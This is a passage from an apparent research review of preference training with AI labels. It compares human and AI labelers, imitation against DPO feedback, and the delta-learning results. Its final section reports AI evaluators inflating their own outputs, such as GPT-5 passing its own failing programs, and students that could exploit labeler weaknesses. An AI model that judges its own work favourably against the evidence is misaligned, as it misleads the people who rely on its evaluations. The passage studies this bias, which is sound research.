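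Most of these mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners in about 9% of the model's pairs and 14% of the human ones. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed more than a third of the time. With half credit for one-sided ties, human ratings matched human rankings about 63% of the time. By the same scoring, one person matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo matched that majority 60.5% of the time. Changing the question format thus altered the verdict about as much as changing who answered it, although some of the difference between formats may come from different people doing the two tasks.

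The evaluation format also affected which reward model appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. Evaluators judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses directly, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings-based reward model and to 45.1% with the rankings-based one. When people rated responses separately, the ratings-based model raised the win rate by 5 percentage points and the rankings-based one by 4.3. Evaluation by GPT-3.5-Turbo showed a similar pattern.

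This experiment used only labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo for training, so it cannot show whether human labels would have led to different results. It does show that the question evaluators are asked can change which of two training methods does better. This pattern does not always hold, since the students that Lee and colleagues trained with direct ratings did well even though people evaluated them by ranking.

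### Later comparisons

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) mainly propose a way to send difficult pairs to people, but they also used DPO to train students entirely on GPT-4o labels or entirely on human labels. They used the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each student with the fine-tuned model as it was before preference training.

On summaries, the AI-labeled student won 59.2% of comparisons and the human-labeled student 60.2%, much as in the Google study. On dialogue, the AI-labeled student won 49.2% and the human-labeled student 55.7%, so training on GPT-4o's labels brought no measurable improvement. With labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini, the win rate on summaries fell to 56.4%.

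The dialogue result seems to contradict the earlier finding for helpfulness, but the two experiments differ in training method and evaluator as well as labeler. The labels treated as human in the 2025 experiment may also be more regular than ordinary crowdworkers' choices, which would give the human-labeled student an advantage that a developer who buys human labels should not expect. After Xu and colleagues corrected the AI labels with a small share of human ones, their reward models predicted 91.8% of the held-out preferences for dialogue and 89.6% for summaries. The reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels from the same sources reached only 72–79%, and the rough calculation above puts the ceiling for summaries near 85%.

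Other recent papers that compare human and AI labels simulate one or both of them. In their main tests, Xia and colleagues created "AI" labels by randomly flipping 40% of the reference labels. Students trained on the resulting mixture did much worse than students trained on the original labels. On summaries, they won 65% of comparisons against reference summaries instead of 80%. Random flips add noise, but they don't reproduce the consistent leanings of a real labeler. In other tests, the larger Qwen3 model stood in for the human annotator in one experiment and for the low-quality AI labeler in another. Simulated labels are a reasonable way to test a correction method, but the size of the gap they produce between students isn't evidence of how real human and AI labels differ.

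The human labels in these papers also come from few sources. Lee and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used OpenAI's Reddit summaries from 2020 and Anthropic's dialogues from 2022. Bai and colleagues used human labels from the same period of Anthropic's work. A peculiarity in either collection could therefore appear in several comparisons and look like a general difference between people and AI. The AI labelers are old as well, and current models may make fewer or different mistakes.

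These datasets contain English summaries and general conversation, so their results may not carry over to expert work or other languages. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. A crowdworker and an AI labeler might both prefer a fluent but medically wrong answer, and their agreement would not show that either was right.

### Why equal win rates do not mean equal behavior

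Lee and colleagues read summaries from their two students and noticed different kinds of mistakes. The human-labeled student sometimes invented details. In one summary it gave the writer's age as 20, which the post neither stated nor implied. In another it added an insult that the writer supposedly aimed at themselves. The AI-labeled student avoided these errors, but some of its summaries contained run-on sentences or ended with "How do I get over this?", a question that was not in the post.

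An evaluator who dislikes both faults could rank the students equally overall, but a developer would need to fix invented facts and clumsy sentences in different ways.

The researchers then asked people to rank 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without telling them which student had written each summary. They found no significant difference, but with only 70 comparisons the margin of error on a win rate is about 12 percentage points, so they could have missed even a 60–40 split. The examples are suggestive, but neither they nor the rankings can establish how common each fault was.

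The two students could also differ in ways the main win rates don't show. They beat the summary baseline 71% and 73% of the time, which could happen if they won on nearly all the same posts, or if both won on only 44% of posts and just one of them won on each of the rest. Likewise, a 50% result in a direct comparison could mean that the summaries were nearly indistinguishable, or that each student was clearly better on half the posts. The evaluators could not declare a tie, so the result does not distinguish between these cases.

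Win rates are especially insensitive to rare habits. If a student adds an unwanted stock phrase to 3% of its responses and loses every comparison in which the phrase appears, its win rate falls by at most three percentage points. That is less than the margin of error with 500 comparisons, which is more than four points. Other traits might not affect the win rate at all, because evaluators do not notice them or do not mind them. For example, someone judging whether a summary is accurate may not notice a slight preference for one political view.

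The labels give a reason to expect some differences between the student trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels. PaLM 2 Large disagreed with the human label on about 31% of the helpfulness pairs in the sample that Lee and colleagues checked, yet people liked the two students equally well. This equal win rate fits two explanations. Many of the disagreements may have been close calls that pushed the student in no consistent direction, or they may have included a consistent leaning that changed the student in ways the evaluators did not penalize.

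A language model helped choose the final version of each student, so AI judgment had some influence on the human-labeled student too, which may have made the two students more alike.

To find an imprint, researchers would need to count specific features in the students' responses, such as invented facts, stock phrases or agreement with false claims. They would also need to train several students on each set of labels, because two training runs on the same labels can produce different habits.

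## Whether gains come from the labels or the responses

A student model trained on AI feedback can learn from both the labeler's choices and the responses the labeler chose between. Developers often take those responses from models much stronger than the student, so the student might improve simply by imitating them. Sharma and colleagues tested this by asking whether a strong model is better used to judge responses or to write them.

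### Feedback compared with imitation

The researchers took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a dataset whose responses came from GPT-3.5. They had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts, which gave them three possible teachers. GPT-4 and Claude also wrote the preference labels.

For plain imitation, they fine-tuned a base model on one teacher's responses to all the prompts. For AI feedback, they fine-tuned it on the teacher's responses to only 10% of the prompts. For each of the other 90%, they paired a response from this student with one from the teacher, had the labeler choose one, and ran DPO on the choices. They chose this split because Llama 7B had learned almost as much from a tenth of the fine-tuning data as from all of it. They scored the students on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which an evaluator compares each response with one from an older OpenAI model.

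Feedback improved most base models by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But base models that imitated GPT-4 or Claude, with no preference labels, did as well as or better than those trained on GPT-3.5's responses and the stronger model's feedback. When the same strong model supplied both the responses to imitate and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. With Claude in both roles, Llama 7B did worse than when every prompt was used to train it to imitate Claude.

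Imitation did this well even though the same model was both labeler and evaluator, which should have helped the students trained on its labels. But the imitating students had learned from that model's responses, and it may have rated text like its own more highly.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI feedback partly made up for a weak teacher model. Popular training pipelines at the time combined GPT-3.5's responses with GPT-4's labels, so part of the apparent benefit of feedback came from using a better model. They claim only that replacing people with AI in the usual training process may give worse results for the money than imitation does. They still consider AI feedback promising if the labels are good and the compared responses include some high-quality ones.

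The researchers do not extend the claim to human feedback, where earlier work had found clear gains over imitation. They suggest, without testing it, that people who write responses in bulk may lack the time, knowledge or incentive to write good ones, but can recognize and prefer a detailed answer. Human labels could then reward qualities that human-written training responses lack. People also find it easier to compare two answers than to write one. For a language model, judging may take more computation than writing, because the model has to read both responses.

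### A simulation with 100 actions

To show how imitation could work better, Sharma and colleagues simulated a model that chooses among 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The actions are like 100 possible answers to one prompt, sorted from worst to best. The teacher's choices center on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th.

One version of the student imitated 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For the other, the researchers drew 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions, labeled them using the true reward, fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model and calculated the ideal student for $\beta=0.1$. This second student improved, but even with labels from the true reward, it earned much less on average than the imitator.

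A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the reward rises evenly from 0 to 1 across the 100 actions, and the student's choices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Multiplying that curve by $e^{r/\beta}$ moves its center by

$$\text{variance}\times\frac{\text{slope of the reward}}{\beta}=100\times\frac{0.01}{0.1}=10$$

Training moves the student's most likely action from 40 to 50, far short of the teacher's 80. If the student's choices had a standard deviation of 20, the same training would move its most likely action by 40, to 80. The benefit of correct labels therefore depends heavily on how varied the student's responses are.

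Lowering $\beta$ to 0.025 would also move the narrower curve to 80. But only about 30 of the million actions in its pairs would lie above 80. The reward model would have very little data in that range, and the student could exploit its errors, as Sharma and colleagues also warn.

The simulation matches the main experiment only loosely, because its pairs contain only the student's actions, whereas each pair in the main experiment included a teacher's response. The researchers included the teacher's response because this produced better students than pairing two student responses, which suggests that the source of the responses matters.

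They also tested whether poor responses explained why Llama 7B gained so little from GPT-4's feedback. They trained Llama 7B on the preference data made with Mistral 7B's responses, and Mistral 7B on the data made with Llama 7B's responses. The table shows the resulting win rates.

| Student | Data with Llama 7B's responses | Data with Mistral 7B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
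| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the base model made a difference of 23.5 points, while changing the responses made one of 2.6, about one standard error, so Llama 7B's own responses were not the main problem. If these pairs followed the usual design, though, GPT-3.5 wrote the other response in each pair in both datasets, and the swap would provide little evidence about the value of the teacher's text.

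### What DPO learns from a teacher's response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out what DPO should learn from a given set of pairs. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of preferred responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently for each prompt, the student that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$$

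The formula depends on the ratio between preferred and rejected responses, so a feature equally common in both has no effect, however good or bad it is. Suppose 30% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones contain a list, and the texts are otherwise alike. The odds of a list are then 1.7 times higher among the preferred responses. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal student's odds of writing one rise by a factor of $1.7^{10}$, or more than 200. Real training may stop long before that, but the student can still end up writing lists more often than they appear in the preferred responses.

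In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, if the labeler usually chose the teacher's response, then most of the rejected responses came from the starting student. In that case, the ideal student would copy the teacher at $\beta=1$. They used $\beta=0.05$, which pushes the student past the teacher in whatever direction separates their responses. This push may explain part of the ten-point gain with GPT-3.5 as teacher, and the labeler would have to do little more than usually pick GPT-3.5's response. A comparison with a fixed rule that always preferred the teacher would show how much GPT-4's judgment added.

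Feedback added little when GPT-4 was the teacher. Overshooting should have helped in that case too, so it cannot be the full explanation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the base models may already have been close to the limit of what they could learn from this kind of training.

The result changes if the developer keeps generating new rejected responses from the current student. At the first training step, the slope of the DPO loss is

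$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The second term averages to zero when the student writes $y_l$, because its probabilities add up to one. This leaves the gradient for ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses, multiplied by $\beta/2$. Pan and colleagues show that this stays approximately true during training if $\beta$ is small, apart from a mild penalty for drifting from the starting model.

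They tested the prediction on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released student that had already had supervised fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the benchmark that corrects for length, the student's score rose from 12.7 to 35.8 after fine-tuning on preferred responses to UltraFeedback prompts. DPO with fresh rejected responses raised it to 37.6. On a smaller dataset, the two methods reached 18.7 and 19.0.

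When the labeler always prefers the teacher's response to the student's, preference training can amount to little more than imitating the teacher. The labels add little because they are easy to predict. If a labeler chose the teacher's response 95% of the time, each label would carry less than 0.3 bits of information. This is consistent with the small benefit Sharma and colleagues found from GPT-4's feedback on GPT-4's responses, although they did not keep replacing the rejected responses with new ones.

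### Gains without stronger responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tests whether students improve only by imitating better text. If they do, training on responses worse than their own should not help. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair.

Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response before training. The researchers then trained it on responses with only two or three headings:

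| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitation of responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings in both responses | 6.1 |

Imitation made the student's writing more like the examples. DPO took it far beyond them, until the student formatted almost every word as a heading. Reversing the labels on the same kinds of text reversed the effect, so the labels determined what the student learned in this case.

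The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in general ability. The researchers filtered UltraFeedback to keep only responses by models weaker than the Llama 3 students. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

Another test paired the 8B model's own responses with those of a 3B model from the same family. Training the 8B model to prefer its own responses raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it to prefer the 3B model's responses lowered the score to 63.2. Both effects are small, but the gain came without any preferred responses from a stronger model.

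They then tried to reproduce the results of Tülu 3, an open model whose preference data relied on much stronger models. Its developers collected responses to about 271,000 prompts, had GPT-4o score them, and paired the best response to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. Geng and colleagues estimate that the scoring cost about $10,000. They kept the prompts and the starting student but always labeled a response from Qwen 2.5 3B as better than one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without having an AI model judge either.

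The student's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.0 with the official Tülu 3 data and to 63.4 with the small models' data. The 3B model that wrote the preferred responses scored only 57.5, and the 1.5B model scored 45.8. The same method raised OLMo 2, another open model, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its original preference data.

Most of the benefit on these benchmarks therefore required neither strong responses nor a strong labeler. It still required labels, since "prefer the larger model" is a labeling rule. That rule depends on knowing which model wrote each response, which an AI labeler normally wouldn't know.

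Geng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation using logistic regression, a simple model that classifies points with a vector of weights. If $\theta_0$ is the student and $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the better and worse teachers, average training moves the student to

$$\theta_0+\lambda\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ grows with the amount of training. Errors that the two teachers share cancel out in the subtraction, and in high dimensions the remaining errors rarely reinforce the student's own. A student with 80% accuracy can thus learn from teachers with 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs with those accuracies would improve it.

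The proof treats the teachers' errors as random, but real models can differ in consistent and unwanted ways. Qwen 2.5 3B was easier to trick into answering harmful requests than the 1.5B model, with a resistance score of 57.6 compared with 71.1. The student's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on data in which the 3B model's responses were preferred to the 1.5B model's, and to 79.1 after training on the Tülu 3 data instead. Geng and colleagues suspect that the extra loss came from preferring the more vulnerable model. If so, the student picked up an unwanted trait through the choice of responses, with no AI labeler involved.

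### Does the gap matter more than the quality?

To measure the effect of the quality gap between paired responses, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5B to 72B parameters. They always treated the larger model's response as the preferred one. They had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5 and used the scores to calculate the average quality gap for each dataset.

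Students generally improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, after which the benefit leveled off. Raising the quality of the preferred responses also helped until they roughly matched the student's own level, but brought little gain beyond that. Two datasets, which preferred the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model, made the student worse. During training, the student became less likely to produce either response in these pairs. The researchers suggest it may have been learning to avoid good answers.

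Pan and colleagues started from the same student but concluded that the quality of the preferred response matters most. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then varied one response in each pair at a time. The AlpacaEval 2 score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 when they always preferred the best response and changed the rejected one. It rose from 25.8 to 36.5 when they always rejected the worst response and improved the preferred one.

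In a further test, better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap between preferred and rejected responses was similar. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred responses identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. The gaps that Pan and colleagues tested may have been wide enough for the benefit to level off, though the two studies measured quality on different scales. Pan and colleagues also found their clearest differences on AlpacaEval 2. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the student's score rose only from 79.3 with the weakest preferred responses to 80.4 with the best. Geng and colleagues drew their conclusion from an average of 11 benchmarks, which gives AlpacaEval 2 much less weight.

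Even on AlpacaEval 2, gains do not require stronger responses. The student trained on Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses scored 36.1, almost the same as the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues got from their best pairs.

The "quality" of a response also depends on the scorer. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to decide which of the five responses was best, and that choice is itself a label. A different scorer could have picked different responses, so calling the preferred responses better partly means that they more closely match what the scorer rates highly. The same applies whenever a developer generates several candidates and has an AI labeler choose the best one.

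### New labels for the same responses

Geng and colleagues also tested the labels more directly by having GPT-4o choose between the Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses. It chose the 3B response in 80.5% of pairs. Students trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, close to the 63.4 for students trained on labels that always preferred the 3B response.

The students had similar averages but differed on individual benchmarks. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions (62.4 against 57.7), but lower on a set of competition math problems (40.6 against 42.6). Its AlpacaEval 2 responses were also about 200 characters longer, which lowered its score on that benchmark. The researchers attribute the extra length to GPT-4o's preference for longer answers.

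This comes close to an imprint in the strict sense, because the students learned from the same texts with different labels. But GPT-4o may not have caused the entire difference in length. The size rule preferred the 3B responses, which averaged 709 tokens, over the 1.5B ones, which averaged 777, so it may have taught its student to write less. We also can't tell from a single comparison how much of the benchmark differences would recur in another training run.

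Earlier evidence suggests that how a labeler's scores are converted into labels has a modest effect. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B, an older open model, on UltraFeedback. Choosing the preferred responses by GPT-4's overall scores raised the model's average score from 56.8 to 60.3, while choosing them by the mean of GPT-4's separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness raised it to 61.0.

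Ivison and colleagues also compared 14 preference datasets. Models trained on those with AI-generated data averaged up to 61.0, against 58.1 for the best human-labeled dataset. The datasets differ in prompts, responses, labels and size, so a developer can't tell from the ranking which of these caused the gap.

A more controlled test in the same study varied the strength of the models that wrote the responses. The researchers made three subsets of 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, one for each level of strength, and kept GPT-4 as labeler. The students averaged 57.3 with responses from strong models, 58.1 with those from middling ones and 57.5 with those from weak ones. Ivison and colleagues took this to suggest that GPT-4's choices mattered more than which models wrote the responses.

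That claim goes further than the evidence, because the test never changed the labeler and so cannot measure how much the labels matter. All three students also improved by only 0.5 to 1.3 points over the starting model, which left little room for differences between them. Scores varied more across subsets with different prompts, from 56.7 to 58.9, but those subsets also differed in size.

The study's comparison of training methods gives better evidence that the labels contribute to the gains. With a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) raised the average score from 56.8 to 62.2, while DPO reached 61.0. The PPO student learned from its own responses, not UltraFeedback's, so copying stronger text cannot explain its gain. The UltraFeedback responses still mattered indirectly, because they determined which differences the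 reward model could learn. In a related result, Lee and colleagues found that a student improved when its own starting checkpoint provided the labels.

### How much of a gain belongs to the labels?

How much of the gain comes from the labels depends on what would replace them. If a developer assigned labels at random, preferred and rejected responses would have the same distribution. In the formula from Pan and colleagues, the ratio of the two distributions would then be one, and the ideal student would not change. In that sense, DPO's whole gain depends on the labels. Replacing GPT-4o with another sensible labeler might change the gain much less. In the test with Qwen responses, the size rule gave a gain of 6.2 points and GPT-4o gave 5.7.

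| Comparison | What changed | What it can assign to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, feedback against imitating GPT-3.5 | Labels, training method and use of the student's responses | An unknown part of the gain of more than ten points |
| Sharma and colleagues, feedback against imitating the labeler | Labels, training method and, in some cases, the teacher | No separate amount; it shows that imitation can replace the feedback |
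| Geng and colleagues, reversed labels | Only which response wins | The difference between the students, including 81.1 against 1.1 headings |
| Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o against the size rule | Only the source of the labels | A 0.5-point difference in the average, and probably the difference in length |
| Pan and colleagues, better preferred responses | The preferred texts, as ranked by a reward model | No separate amount, because the ranking also selects the texts |
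| Ivison and colleagues, strong against weak writers | The models that wrote the responses | Nothing, because GPT-4 supplied all the labels |

A fuller test would have two labelers judge the same responses from a strong model and the same responses from a weak one, then train several students on each of the four datasets. For pairs from different models, a useful fifth condition would label them by a rule based only on which model wrote each response. If one labeler's students wrote longer answers with both sets of responses, the labels would be the likely cause. If the extra length appeared only with the strong model's responses, it would depend on what that model had given the labeler to choose from.

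## Whether AI labelers favour their own text

Self-preference is a tendency to rate one's own text above equally good text by others. In some of the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 labeled pairs that contained one of its own responses. It may choose its own response in such a pair because that response is better, which is correct labeling rather than self-preference.

### Separating merit from bias

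An obvious measure is the gap between how often a labeler votes for its own responses and how often they really are better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this gap into two parts:

$$\text{gap}=(1-A)\,U-A\,(1-M)$$

$A$ is the share of pairs in which the labeler's own response is better. $U$ is the average probability that the labeler votes for its own response when that response is worse, and $M$ is the average probability that it does so when its own response is better. The term with $U$ counts the votes that the labeler's responses got when they were worse, and the term with $M$ counts the votes that they did not get when they were better.

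The two terms can cancel out. Suppose the labeler's response is better in 80% of pairs, with $U$ at 50% and $M$ at 87.5%. Both terms equal 0.1 and the gap is zero, although the labeler chooses its own response in half the pairs where that response is worse. Researchers therefore need to look at $U$ separately. A high $U$ does not prove bias either, because a labeler that cannot tell which of two math solutions is right will guess, and so pick its own wrong solution about half the time.

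### Do models prefer text because they recognize it?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) made the first attempt to find a cause of self-preference. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize 1,000 news articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two datasets that also contain human-written summaries. They then showed each model an article with two unlabeled summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. In one test they asked it to choose the better summary, and in the other they asked it to choose the one it had written.

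Like Lee and colleagues, the researchers averaged each model's answer probabilities over both orders of the summaries. Without averaging, the results for the weaker models would have meant little, because reversing the order changed the preferred summary in 58% of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of other models. All three models tested preferred their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people. When two models judged the same pairs, their average preferences for their own text added up to more than one. On at least some articles, then, each model favored its own summary, and at least one of them must have been wrong about which was better.

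To test whether recognition causes preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both exceeded 90% accuracy. Their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognize them, even when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The relationship was the same in models fine-tuned to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, and in models fine-tuned to answer at random or always answer "1".

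In a further experiment, each summary carried an author label. On XSUM, swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so these models tended to choose whichever summary the prompt attributed to them. Swapping labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

Panickssery and colleagues present this as evidence for a causal link, not proof. The recognition training and the preference test have almost the same format, so a model that has learned to answer with the number of its own summary may keep doing so when the question changes to quality. That would produce the straight-line relationship between recognition and self-preference even if recognition had no effect on an ordinary model's judgments. The study also had no independent measure of which summaries were better.

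### Tasks with checkable answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided the quality problem in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using math problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each model judged every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

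The researchers focused on pairs with exactly one correct answer. They called self-preference legitimate if the labeler chose its own correct answer and harmful if it chose its own wrong one. When Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model, preferred its own solution to a math problem in such a pair, that solution was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. On the knowledge questions, it did so 73% of the time.

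These percentages are compatible because strong models make few mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 95 of 100 such pairs and chooses its own answer in 93 of those 95. In the five pairs where it is wrong, it chooses its own answer four times. Then 93 of its 97 votes for itself are justified, about 96%, but its harmful rate is 80%. Stronger models generally had higher harmful rates on math and knowledge questions, but they were wrong less often.

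This design shows which answer is better, but not why the labeler chose the worse one. It selects questions that the labeler answered incorrectly, and the labeler is likely to judge other answers to those questions badly too. A labeler that incorrectly answered 12 may vote for any solution that ends in 12.

### Another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues added the missing comparison. For each question on which the labeler had done worse than a reference response, they found another model that had also done worse. They then had the labeler compare that model's answer with the same reference. The surplus is the difference between two vote probabilities:

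$$\Delta=P(\text{vote for own inferior answer})-P(\text{vote for other model's inferior answer})$$

If the question merely confuses the labeler, the two probabilities should be similar. The researchers applied this test to 16 models and nine datasets, repeating four earlier studies. These included studies by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, as well as *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures self-preference on open-ended tasks. For such tasks, other language models judged which answers were worse.

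Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the new baseline. Half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed a zero or negative surplus. Individual results vary widely around the averages, as this selection shows. The third column is the second minus the surplus.

| Labeler and task | Vote for own inferior answer | Implied vote for another's | Surplus, points | Questions |
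|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, math | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 | 144 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM summaries | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 | 173 |

The figure for Qwen2.5-72B on math starts at 54.1% instead of 86% because Roytburg and colleagues averaged vote probabilities, while Chen and colleagues counted final verdicts.

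On the summarization tasks from the 2024 study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored other models' inferior summaries over their own. This weakens the original evidence but does not show that these models are biased against themselves. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and another model's "inferior" summary may have been closer in quality to the better summary than the labeler's own was. Wrong math answers pose a similar problem, since the labeler may find its own mistake more convincing than another model's. The researchers repeated the analysis using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake, and found consistent but less precise results.

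The 10.4% figure may also matter more in practice than it sounds. If a labeler gives its own inferior answers 40% of the vote, a tenth of that is about four percentage points. In the earlier illustration of training, a labeler that preferred a feature only 55% of the time could raise the feature's frequency from 10% to 45%. A four-point surplus on the questions a labeler got wrong is a narrower leaning, but it is not obviously negligible.

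More recent models can show a much larger effect. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), 12 models judged whether responses met specific criteria, such as whether a program would pass a given test. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs on 128 of the 337 tests they failed, or 38%. Its average error rate for programs by unrelated models was 1.9%.

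Better models make mistakes that are harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues also compared programs that had failed the same tests. GPT-5 was still five to 12 times as likely to pass its own program as one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B or gpt-oss-120b. The uncertainty ranges were wide, but all lay well above a ratio of one. This is strong evidence that GPT-5 overrates its own code. It may do so because it repeats the misunderstanding that caused the bug, regardless of who wrote the code.

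The same study found no such bias for Qwen3-235B on code. On medical questions, the two Llama models wrongly credited their own answers less often than those of unrelated models (25% against 31% for Llama 4 Scout, and 17% against 24% for Llama 4 Maverick). On instruction-following, most of the 12 models' estimates pointed towards self-preference, but only two were statistically significant. Among the open models tested in several formats on that task, pairwise comparison produced considerably more self-preference than scoring by criteria. This matters for training because ordinary preference labels come from pairwise comparisons.

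Studies disagree on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it substantially reduced harmful self-preference, especially in models trained to reason at length. Using their stricter baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results, including increases for Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on instruction-following when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

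### Do labelers favor predictable text?

An AI labeler might favor its own writing without recognizing it, because the text is easy for it to predict. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model gives each successive token a high probability. Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 10 if each has a probability of one tenth. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, but text by others can have low perplexity too.

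Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether AI labelers favor their own text, using 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had compared two chatbots' responses. In one, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's response, but GPT-4, when asked to judge, preferred its own.

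The researchers first measured bias by comparing GPT-4's votes with people's. When people preferred GPT-4's response, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other response, it agreed only 42.5% of the time, a difference of 0.520. But an unbiased labeler could produce a difference this large. If GPT-4's response was better in 95% of the 2,238 pairs and people chose the wrong one 8% of the time, people would prefer the other response in about 273 pairs, close to the 278 observed. GPT-4's response would actually be better in 170 of those 273. A labeler that always chose correctly would therefore agree with people on only 38% of them, and on over 99% of the remaining pairs.

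The perplexity test is more informative. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs by how much more predictable one response was than the other, then compared the votes of six open models with those of people. Four models favored predictable text more strongly than people did. These four treated their own text much like anyone else's when the difference in perplexity was similar. The team could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the highest bias score in the study, so they could not test whether predictability explains its bias.

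Later results suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference when an open model compared answers in different languages. The model still favored English when perplexity was equal. In the coding test by Pombal and colleagues, open models were 1.48 times as likely to overrate their own programs as programs by unrelated models, even among the most predictable quarter.

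Pombal and colleagues also asked the open models which outputs they had written. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for a model's own programs that it recognized and 0.72 for those it did not. This supports the view that models favor their own text because they recognize it, but a model may also claim a program because it looks correct, in which case the claim would reflect approval of the program. Recognition made less difference on medical questions and instruction-following.

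The two accounts may also overlap, since a model could use predictability to recognize its own text. In training, a labeler that responds to authorship can favor only its own text, while one that responds to predictability can favor any text that resembles what it would have written, including the student's.

### What the label can reward

Panickssery, Chen, Roytburg, Wataoka, Pombal and their colleagues found bias in judging but did not train students on the resulting labels. Pombal and colleagues leave that to future work, but they expect self-preference to make students exploit the labeler's weaknesses sooner. What a student could learn depends on who wrote the responses in each pair.

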